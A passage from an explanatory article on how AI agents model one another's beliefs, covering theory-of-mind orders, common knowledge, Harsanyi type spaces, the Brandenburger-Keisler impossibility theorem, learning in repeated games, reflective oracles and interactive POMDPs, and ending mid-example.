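# Whether AI systems can reason coherently about one another's internal models, and what happens when their interpretations diverge

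## What does it mean for one AI system to model another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents now run on a language model, a neural network that learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and that can follow instructions, write messages and operate software. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in one environment, and what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. An agent does better if it can anticipate the others, and to do that it needs some model of them. For example, it may have to work out whether a partner has finished its share of the job, or what a rival bidder will accept.

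An agent's internal model is whatever inside it determines its expectations about the world and other agents. "Believes" and "knows" are shorthand for the contents of that model, and computer scientists used the words this way long before language models existed. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, point out that network engineers usually reason that a sender "knows" a packet has arrived once the acknowledgement comes back. The claim is only about what follows from the sender's history of messages, and doesn't credit the sender with inner experience.

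### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to another agent and use them to predict what it will do. The term comes from research on animals. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, called the ability a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because assuming them makes it possible to make predictions. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person with a problem, such as being stuck in a locked cage or shivering because of a faulty heater. They then offered it photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as a key or a lit wick. The chimpanzee consistently chose the correct one. Premack and Woodruff explained this by supposing that it understood what the person was trying to do, though an animal that had only learned to associate keys with cages would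 pick the same photograph. The concept remains loosely defined for machines. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers kept building partial models of the ability without defining it rigorously.

Take two agents, A and B, that share the job of preparing a document for a client. A writes the file, and B sends it out once A has finished. One afternoon things stand like this:

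- A believes that the file is final.
- B believes that A believes the file is a draft.
- A believes that B believes A will edit the file.

Only the first of these is about the file itself. B's belief is first-order, meaning that it is about what another agent believes about the world, and it is false. A's belief about B is second-order because it is about what B believes about another agent's mind, in this case A's own intentions. It is true, since B thinks A hasn't finished and does expect more edits.

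B's first-order belief makes it wait for an edit that will never come. A can foresee the wait and end it with one message only because A has the second-order belief. If A tracked what B believed about the document but not what B believed about A, it would not know why the document was not going out. Cuzzolin reports an argument, from work on how people and AI systems understand each other, that one-way, first-order models are not enough and that at least second-order models are needed.

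A second-order belief is true if it matches what the other agent believes, even if the other agent is mistaken. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of first-order and second-order beliefs separately. They had pairs of language-model agents negotiate over five issues, and gave each agent a private table of points that set how much it valued every outcome. Afterwards they asked each agent what mattered most to its partner. The agents got this right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. When asked what their partner believed about *them*, the agents matched the partner's actual answer 72.5% of the time. So the agents predicted their partners' beliefs more often than those beliefs were correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents understand the conversation much better than they understand their partner's mind. This seems right,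 since both partners read the same transcript and an agent can often guess what the other concluded from it, including any mistakes.

Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer introduced the standard psychological test of second-order belief in 1985. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, a study of children with autism, describes it. Two characters see an ice-cream van in the park. Later, someone tells each of them separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither learns that the other has heard. The child being tested must say where the first character thinks the second will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is the park, even though both characters know the van is at the church. Children generally start to pass at about six or seven.

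A wrong answer on such a test can be informative. In a similar story from *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, Ayla moves some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box and doesn't notice Murat watching through the window. A child who says "toy box" when asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate is wrong, but that would be the right answer to the easier questions of where the chocolate is and where Murat will look.

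Researchers count orders differently. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a paper on robots whose movements should reveal their goals, treats "Bob thinks that Alice thinks X" as first-order, as in the example of the file. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, assigns order 1 to anyone's plain belief about the world, so B's belief about A would be order 2. The order also depends on the standpoint. B's belief about A is first-order for B, but a language model that reads the story from outside and has to say what B thinks A believes is reasoning at second order, like the child with the ice-cream van. Tests of language models mostly take the outside standpoint, since they commonly set a question's order by counting the beliefs nested in its wording, as *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes.

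### Inferring a belief and reading a network

"Modelling another agent's internal model" can mean two different activities. In one, B infers what A believes from A's behaviour alone, such as its messages, its edits, the name it gave the file and how long it has been silent. In the other, B (or a tool that B uses) looks inside the neural network that runs A and tries to interpret its internal representations, the patterns of numerical activity that carry information about the file, the client or B. Whoever runs the network can record every number in it, whereas psychologists have to rely almost entirely on behaviour.

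Access to a network's recorded activations does not necessarily settle everything that inference from behaviour leaves open. The recording does not include an explanation of what the activations represent, and two separately trained networks may carry the same information in different patterns.

Behaviour is a poor guide to how an agent arrives at its predictions. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of opening a door for a colleague. One person does it after considering what the colleague wants, another because it is customary, and an onlooker sees no difference. The paper also mentions Maia, a chess program that learned from human games. When a position offers several sensible moves, Maia predicts the human player's choice about half the time, without any explicit reflection on what the player is thinking.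 B could likewise predict A's edits from long familiarity with A's habits, with nothing inside B that corresponds to "A believes the file is a draft". B would then have an internal model of A, but not a theory of mind as the paper defines it, which requires making sense of observations by reasoning about things that cannot be observed.

### What makes a model of another agent coherent

An agent's model of another agent is coherent when it contains no contradictions, it fits the evidence the first agent has, and the first agent acts in a way that follows from the beliefs it attributes to the second. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

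Suppose the file's name ends in "draft", but A said in its latest message that it has finished with the file. B infers from the name that A considers the file a draft, and from the message that A considers it final. B stores both conclusions, then asks A for the remaining edits. Evidence supports each conclusion, and the request follows from the first, but they can't both be true of A at the same time.

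Contradictions can be harder to spot when an agent reasons differently in predicting actions from minds than in inferring minds from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, devised a check for this. Suppose a language model is told that a festival visitor went to the later of two films, believing it to be a romance, and infers that the visitor likes action films. The inference is odd but, on their account, consistent if the same model, given that taste and that belief, would also have predicted the later film. They ran the check on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in two small invented worlds, one with fruit in containers and one with film screenings. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would do resembled human ones more than those of any simpler rule they tried. Yet it fell short of consistency in both worlds, even on a lenient version that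 required only that the inferred state of mind reproduce the action. The tests date from November 2024 and cover a single model, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but the check works on any model that can answer both kinds of question.

A model can also be incoherent because it doesn't fit the evidence. Suppose A writes to B, "the file is final". B receives the message and has no reason to doubt it, but still believes that A considers the file a draft. B's model of A is internally consistent, and B acts on it by waiting for edits, but it doesn't account for the message. If the message had been lost, B's belief would be equally false but not incoherent. A coherent model can therefore be inaccurate, and two agents can each have a coherent model of the other and still disagree.

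Li and colleagues found a clear case of poor fit. They showed fixed transcripts of their negotiations to language models that had not taken part, each of which had its own private table of points. These readers named a negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when their own table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when it was the inverse. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, so readers that relied only on the transcript would have scored the same in both. The readers were projecting their own priorities onto the negotiator, even though they had an entire negotiation as evidence. Cuzzolin's principle that an agent should use its own thinking to simulate others is meant for cases *when it has no evidence about them*.

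Finally, B may have a consistent and well-founded belief that A is still working on a draft, record that belief in its log, and send the file to the client anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a gap between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the prediction. Whether sending the file is incoherent depends on B's goal, since it would make sense if the goal were to show the client unfinished work.

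### Mutual and common knowledge

If the person who set the task tells A and B in separate private messages that the file is final, both know it, but B may well think that A doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact mutual knowledge when every member of a group knows it, and notes that this implies nothing about what the members think the others know. In the ice-cream story, too, the van's new location is mutual knowledge, but each character expects the other to go to the park.

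A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ" and get the higher levels by repetition:

E¹φ = Eφ

Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ)

Cφ = E¹φ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Here ∧ means "and", and Cφ means that φ is common knowledge. "Knows" is stricter than "believes", because an agent can know only what is true.

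An old puzzle about muddy children shows why the upper levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew that someone was muddy, so Eφ held. But Alice, unsure of her own forehead, had to allow that Bob might see no mud, so E²φ did not hold. After the announcement, each knows that the other knows, and Alice can reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would answer yes to the first question. He answers no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question. Halpern and Moses remark that it would not have helped if the father had told each child the same thing in private.

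Agents that exchange messages cannot easily replace that announcement. If A writes to B that the file is final and B reads the message, B knows the file is final, but A does not know that B has read it. If B's acknowledgement reaches A, then A knows that B knows, but B cannot be sure that it arrived. Each further message can add a level of knowledge, but its sender still cannot be sure that it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, agents cannot reach common knowledge this way. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later paper, gives a sense of why by noting that each agent would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

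This is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. Many tasks need only a fixed number of levels (two muddy children need only E²), and Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can attain. They also show that all the levels are equivalent for processors whose knowledge depends entirely on a shared memory. A team of language-model agents with a shared folder only partly meets that condition, because each agent also has its own record of the conversation and may not have read everything in the folder.

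### Four kinds of divergence

Even when neither agent has made a slip, A's picture and B's picture may not match, and the mismatch can have several sources.

Two AI systems that model each other may reason to different depths. An agent can model its partner as something that models no one, as something that models it in return, and so on. Under the definition in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an agent always takes its partner to be exactly one level shallower than itself, so two agents of equal depth are both wrong about each other's depth. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of depth as a separate step that comes before any inference about beliefs. In its account, an agent that reasons too shallowly may miss a partner's bad intentions, while one that reasons too deeply may suspect a cooperative partner of harm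 for no reason.

A and B may also have different internal representations, so interpreting A's network in terms of B's can produce nonsense or, worse, a plausible but false account.

The problem may instead be that the two systems use the same word differently in their messages. A writes "final" to mean that it won't edit the text again, but B takes it to mean that the document can go to the client. Each uses the word correctly by its own definition, and neither sees any sign of a problem until the client opens the document.

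The remaining kind can arise with three agents even when no two of them conflict. For example, A is sure that version 2 of a file is newer than version 1, B is sure that version 3 is newer than version 2, and C is sure that version 1 is newer than version 3. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but no ordering of the versions fits all three. An agent can't discover this by comparing its belief with only one other agent's.

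## Can two reasoners model each other completely without contradiction?

The document example stopped after two levels of belief, but the levels can continue without end. A has a belief about the file, a belief about what B believes about the file, a belief about what B believes A believes about it, and so on. A complete model of B would include all of B's beliefs, including B's model of A, which itself contains a model of B. Game theorists encountered this regress in the 1960s while analysing games whose players don't know each other's payoffs, and they found a way to describe it without contradiction. No one constructed a large class of agents that can also learn to predict one another until 2016, and those agents rely on a device that no computer can fully implement.

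### How a type stores an endless series of beliefs

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed replacing the series, or belief hierarchy, with a single object called a player's type. Mertens and Zamir quote his description of a type as a summary of a player's own payoffs and main beliefs in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). Each player knows its own type but generally not the others' types. Mathematically, a type is a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the other players' types.

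Suppose that the file is either final or a draft, and that A and B have two possible types each:

| Type | What an agent of this type believes |
|---|---|
| A1 | The file is certainly final. B is type B1 with probability 70% and type B2 with probability 30%. |
| A2 | The file is certainly a draft, and B is certainly type B2. |
| B1 | With probability 90% the file is final and A is type A1. With probability 10% it is a draft and A is type A2. |
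| B2 | The file is certainly a draft, and A is certainly type A2. |

If A is type A1, it is sure that the file is final. It also thinks there is a 70% chance that B is 90% sure of this, and a 30% chance that B is sure the file is a draft. Following the table one step further gives A's belief about what B believes A believes. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is 90% sure that A is sure the file is final. Each further pass through the table gives another level of belief, without limit. Siniscalchi (2007) notes in *Epistemic Game Theory* that Harsanyi saw this ease in representing beliefs about beliefs as the particular strength of his method.

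The drawback of such a small table is that it leaves out almost every possible hierarchy. No type in it is 60% sure that the file is final, so an agent that reasons with the table can't represent a partner who is. Mertens and Zamir asked whether some larger set of types leaves nothing out. They built up the hierarchies level by level and required each one to be coherent in two respects. A player's beliefs at a higher level have to agree with its beliefs at lower levels, so if A gives "final" a probability of 70%, its joint beliefs about the file and B's opinion of the file must also add up to 70% for "final". A player also has to be certain of its own beliefs. Mertens and Zamir proved that one can always extend a hierarchy that meets these conditions by another level, and that the process has a limit. For two players, the limit is a set T of types for which

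T = Π(S × T)

where S is the set of possible states of the world and Π stands for the set of all probability distributions over what is in the brackets. The equation looks circular, since it defines types by means of types, but Mertens and Zamir showed that a set with this property exists. Every type in it is a distribution over the world and the other player's type, and every such distribution is a type in it.

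Their proof requires S to be compact. Any finite set of states is compact, and so is the set of all numbers from 0 to 1. *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information* (Heifetz 1993) extended the result to a much wider family of sets, provided the probabilities are sufficiently well behaved. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet 1998) showed that a universal set of types exists even when no notion of nearness is defined on the states. But Heifetz and Samet also found that some coherent hierarchies then correspond to no type, so guaranteeing that the universal set contains every coherent hierarchy requires more structure.

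Coherence in this sense applies to each agent separately, so two agents can have coherent hierarchies that are inconsistent with each other. Mertens and Zamir call a situation consistent if every player's beliefs could result from updating a single probability distribution over all states of the world on that player's private information. (Aumann's agreement theorem starts from the same kind of shared distribution.) The beliefs in the table above are inconsistent, although each row is free of contradiction. A1 thinks there is a 30% chance that it is dealing with B2, but B2 is certain that it is not dealing with A1, and no distribution that gives A1 any chance of occurring can produce both beliefs. Mertens and Zamir also prove that a player can work out from its own information whether the situation is consistent.

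### A belief that no model can contain

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) asked whether one model can contain every belief about each other that the players can describe. Their models use possibilities instead of probabilities. Ann and Bob each have a set of states, and in each of her states Ann considers some of Bob's states possible and rules out the others.

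Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if she also considers possible every state in which it is true. An assumption is therefore her strongest belief about Bob, and it implies all the others. If Bob might think a file is final, nearly final or a draft, and Ann has ruled out only "draft", she assumes that he thinks it is final or nearly final. She also believes that he has some opinion of the file, but she doesn't assume this, because it would also be true if he thought the file was a draft.

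Counting shows why it is hard for both players to have enough states to assume every set of the other's states. If Bob has three states, they form seven non-empty sets, so Ann needs at least seven states to be able to assume each one. But Ann's seven states form 127 non-empty sets, so Bob needs 127 states, and Ann then needs even more. Infinitely many states don't help, because Georg Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members.

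This may seem unfair to Ann and Bob, who only need to assume what they can put into words. An ordinary language can describe far fewer sets of states than exist when the number of states is infinite. Brandenburger and Keisler found that describable beliefs are already enough to cause a contradiction, and their example is this sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

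Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She thinks Bob assumes that she believes this, and she does. So in her view his assumption is right, and she doesn't believe that it is wrong, which contradicts the supposition.

Suppose she doesn't believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. She still believes that Bob assumes she does. Since she doesn't, she sees his assumption as wrong, so she does believe it is wrong.

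Both answers lead to a contradiction, so no one can have the beliefs that the sentence describes. The reasoning resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof doesn't need the word "wrong" or the unstated premise that Ann knows her own mind. It replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a condition D on Ann's states: in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible, Bob rules out the state that Ann is in. Let x be a state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

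- If D is true of x, choose any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x. By D, Bob rules out x there. But Bob also assumes D there, so he considers possible every state of which D is true, including x.
- If D is false of x, then in at least one state that Ann considers possible, Bob does not rule out x. But Bob assumes D there, so he considers possible only states of which D is true, and D must be true of x after all.

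Brandenburger and Keisler compare this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) treats the argument as a two-person form of diagonalisation, the technique behind Cantor's theorem. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses the sentence as an example of an unbelievable formula and discusses whether it belongs with G. E. Moore's "It is raining but I don't believe it".

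Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other that the language can express and that is true in some state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some" applied to what the players consider possible. Every model therefore has at least one hole, a statement that could be true of one player but that the other never assumes. In every model, at least one of six fairly simple statements is a hole. The six include "Bob rules out nothing" and "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

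Slightly weaker demands lead to no contradiction. If the players only have to be able to *believe* each possible statement, complete models exist, because a player who is certain that the other is in one exact state believes everything that is true in that state. The contradiction is also avoided if Ann must be able to assume everything about Bob but Bob need not be able to do the same for Ann.

The theorem is also consistent with Mertens and Zamir's result. Their universal set contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, but that doesn't mean a player can assume every statement expressible in first-order logic. Brandenburger and Keisler attribute the existence results mainly to assumptions about topology, the mathematics of nearness and limits. They construct models in which a player can assume any non-empty compact set of states, and show that these models are complete for a language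 without the word "not". In that language a player can express "Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers hers possible", but not its negation, which is D, so the players can't state the paradox.

Such a hole is probably harmless for an agent predicting whether its partner will edit a file. It matters more to game theorists, because at least two derivations of backward induction (solving a game by reasoning from its last move to its first) need complete models, and both have to restrict the players' language to get them.

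### Two players that try to predict each other

A coherent model of another agent can still be wrong. Agents normally have to improve their models by watching what the others do, which is difficult when the others are watching and revising their own models too.

The game of matching pennies shows the problem in a simple form. Players A and B simultaneously choose heads or tails. A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose neither player uses chance and each correctly predicts the other's move. Then A makes the same move as B, and B makes the opposite move to A, which can't both happen. For example, if A expects tails, it plays tails, but if B foresees this, B plays heads and A's prediction is wrong. More computing power wouldn't solve this for A, because the better B is at predicting A, the more reliably B's move makes A's prediction wrong.

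The players can avoid the contradiction by tossing their pennies. Each can then correctly predict that the other will show heads with probability 50%, and neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. A strategy here is a rule that gives a move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play.

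Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, ask when players in an endlessly repeated game will reach an equilibrium without starting at one. Each player knows its own payoffs and begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using. It plays a best response to its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, so strategies that predicted the latest moves well become more probable and those that predicted them badly become less so. Each prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the opponent's actual strategy a probability above zero. Kalai and Lehrer prove that players who meet this condition eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

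A starting probability of one in a billion is enough, because the probability of a strategy that predicts better than its rivals can grow from any value except zero. The players also don't have to identify each other's strategies exactly, because two strategies that differ only in how they would respond to moves nobody makes lead to the same predictions.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to come by

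The condition is hard to satisfy for both players at once, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case where it works. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play this game repeatedly and consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round (which may never come) or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is to cooperate until a defection seems close enough, and then defect, which is a strategy of the same form. So each player's actual strategy is one that the other considers possible, and they end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

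The priors become more realistic if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. But the best response to the larger set of strategies is no longer in the set, so each player follows a strategy to which the other gave zero probability.

The same thing happens in matching pennies, even with priors that look very broad. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin, and considers every possible bias. After ten rounds in which B has shown heads six times, A might estimate the chance of heads at 58%. A's best response is then to play heads for certain. B thinks A is tossing a coin, but A is following a fixed rule that depends on B's past moves. B is also following a fixed rule based on A's past moves, while A thinks B is tossing a coin. Both priors therefore exclude the truth, however long the game goes on.

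Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs meet a diversity condition he calls neutrality, each player will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. A later version of the argument, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), shows that for a large class of games, no beliefs are at once learnable, consistent and diverse in the required sense. In other words, a player prepared to learn any strategy in a varied set usually has a best response outside that set.

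Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that a player only has to be able to learn *optimal* play, rather than be prepared for any strategy. This weaker requirement, he argues, can be consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, in which the players gain by matching each other's choices. This makes sense, because a player in a coordination game wants its partner to predict it correctly, while a predictable player in matching pennies loses the dollar.

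Nachbar's players are Bayesian, but Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, obtained a negative result that doesn't depend on how the players form their predictions. They change the stakes of matching pennies. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the pennies differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much it likes each outcome but not how much the other does. Foster and Young first assume that the players care only about the current day.

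As before, both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a strictly rational player randomises only if its options are exactly equally good. Say that after ten days B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. For B to be indifferent, the following equation must hold, where *u* is the value that B places on an outcome:

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake)

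B's forecast can depend only on its initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play allow only finitely many histories, so B can make only finitely many forecasts. But B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly satisfy the equation for any of those forecasts is zero. The same is true of A. So on any given day, at least one player is making a bad prediction.

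Players who look ahead can try longer-term strategies and detect more complicated patterns in each other's behaviour. But according to the abstract of Foster and Young's paper, the players' predicted probability of some action is still substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

The result applies to certain games and to players who learn only from observed moves. It doesn't cover agents that can talk or read each other's code, so it doesn't show that rational agents in general can't understand each other. The indifference argument also relies on perfect optimisation, so it wouldn't apply to a player willing to randomise whenever its options were *nearly* equal.

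Foster and Young also consider a game of matching pennies in which each player assumes that the other's past frequency of heads will continue, and responds accordingly. Over time, the players' average behaviour approaches the Nash equilibrium. An observer who looked only at the averages might conclude that each player had learned to predict the other's next move, even though neither had.

### A device that can answer questions about itself

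The failures above have a common cause. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. If A and B each have a prior that covers every strategy a computer program could follow, calculating the best response to those strategies generally takes more than a computer program can do. Each agent's own strategy is then missing from the other's prior.

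Leike and colleagues solved this with a reflective oracle, an idea that dates from 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device from which a program can get answers that it could not compute. A query to a reflective oracle O names a program T, an input x and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The oracle must return an answer according to two rules:

- If T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
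- If T outputs 0 on input x with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

When neither rule applies, O may return either answer or pick one at random. This happens when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and can happen when T might run forever without any output. The oracle is "reflective" because T may query O, so some of O's answers concern programs whose behaviour depends on O's answers.

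This seems to lead to a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0 (a query with a threshold of 1/2), and then output the opposite of the answer.

1. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0. The oracle should then have returned 0.
2. If the oracle always returned 0, the program would always output 1, and the oracle should have returned 1.
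3. If the oracle returned 1 with some probability q, the program would output 1 with probability 1 − q. Unless q is exactly 1/2, the program's probability of outputting 1 lies above or below the threshold, so one of the rules applies and the oracle isn't allowed to randomise.
4. If q is 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither rule applies, the oracle may randomise, and nothing contradicts anything.

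So every reflective oracle has to answer this query by tossing a fair coin, for the same reason that the solution to matching pennies is for each player to toss one.

Reflective oracles exist for all programs at once, but the original proof gave no method for constructing one. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes the first *k* queries, runs each program for *k* steps, and searches for a table of rounded answers that satisfies the rules so far. It then increases *k* and refines the table. The tables converge on a reflective oracle, which makes the oracle "limit-computable", but the algorithm gives no measure at any stage of how close the current table is. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Even with access to one, a program can't decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, because the oracle's random answers leave out too much information.

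Suppose the players can use any strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This class contains every ordinary computable strategy and, more importantly, the best responses of Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the class. The program that calculates A's best response has the same oracle as the programs that represent A's opponents, so A no longer has to be more powerful than the players it is modelling. A and B can each include the other in their priors, and both priors can contain a grain of truth.

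That isn't always enough if the players also have to learn how their environment works. An agent that fears irreversible mistakes may never try the actions that would correct its false beliefs. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore. If all players use this method, they converge in any computable environment to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

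In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the 2016 paper did not correctly state and prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players in a known game, because it concentrated on unknown environments and Thompson sampling. Their paper, which shares two authors with the original, proves that such players, with suitable beliefs over the oracle-based class, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. They find it surprising that the players arrive at equilibria involving chance, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise.

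The positive results don't contradict Foster and Young's result because they apply to different situations. Foster and Young draw the players' payoffs from a continuous range, and no program can compute most of the numbers in such a range. The positive results require a computable game, and they give all the players an oracle that Foster and Young's players lack.

### Agents that predict themselves

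An ordinary Bayesian agent predicts its surroundings but treats its own actions as free choices, even though its partner is predicting them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent should model itself as part of the world. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a "universe" that contains the agent, the other agents and everything else. The agents use these hypotheses to predict their own next actions as well as what they will observe.

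Meulemans and colleagues give their agents a prior over all computable universes, with more probability on those that shorter programs can describe. They use reflective oracles to ensure that the prior contains a grain of truth even if the universe is full of similar agents. They call the result "infinite-order theory of mind". An agent achieves this without writing out an endless list of beliefs about beliefs, because its predictions of the others and their predictions of it are consistent with one another, so going up another level would change nothing.

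Self-prediction also changes how the agents behave. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share part of their description. The prior therefore gives similar agents a higher probability, and an agent's own choice becomes evidence of what others like it will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, a self-predicting agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Under the standard theory it would defect, because its choice can't *cause* the copy to do anything.

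Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Those who prefer causal decision theory can accept the mathematics of mutual prediction without accepting this advice. The main convergence result is that the agents approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly optimal *given its own beliefs*, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. An agent that overestimates the similarity may cooperate with a partner that does not cooperate in return.

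### What the agents in these proofs have that real ones lack

The most obvious obstacle to applying these results to real systems is the oracle. A real system could run an approximation, but no one can tell how close it is at a given time, so an agent that relied on it could not determine when its predictions were reliable. The prior is also out of reach, because no machine can weigh every computable universe. The convergence theorems describe the limit of endless play, whereas A and B may exchange only a few messages before the document goes out.

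The agents must also share the *same* oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a solution that all the players know. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself and outputs whatever the oracle returns. The oracle would be correct whether it returned 1 or 0. If A used an oracle that returned 1 and B used one that returned 0, each would have a consistent model of the program, but they would make opposite predictions. The theory rules out this divergence by assuming a shared oracle.

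Agents built on language models share no such device, though two copies of one model do share their training. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between their agents and these systems, since a model that continues a transcript can predict both an agent's actions and the replies. But they note that developers normally use the predictive model only as a starting point, then train the agent by rewarding what worked in the past. Such training treats the environment as fixed, which it isn't if the other agents are learning too. Designers who can't solve the whole regress can still make it finite, for example by having an agent reason only a set number of levels deep, but the agent will then be wrong about any partner that goes deeper.

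## How are AI agents built to model one another?

Some agents model others with the Bayesian reasoning of the game theorists, but stop it at a fixed depth. Other agents use their own decision-making as a stand-in for their partner's, learn to predict partners from examples, or write down a prediction in English before they act.

### Listing the minds a partner might have

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. The agent gives every possible state a probability, revises the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the paper's main example, one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a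 tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one move left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. Two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

Suppose a second agent can also open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the second agent as noise, a fixed chance that the tiger moved between growls, so two growls are weaker evidence of where it is. In an *interactive* POMDP, the first agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. It also listens for creaking doors. If it hears none, the other agent is probably still listening too, and the earlier growls are still good evidence.

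A model of the other agent can be as crude as treating every action as equally likely. More detailed models represent the agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing the best action given them.

Suppose B has two such models of A. In one, A believes the file is final, and in the other, A believes it is a draft. B gives each a probability of 0.5, then sees that A has left the file untouched for an hour. B works out what A would do under each model and concludes that the chance of seeing this is 0.9 if A believes the file is final and 0.3 if A believes it is a draft. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A believes the file is final is now

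(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

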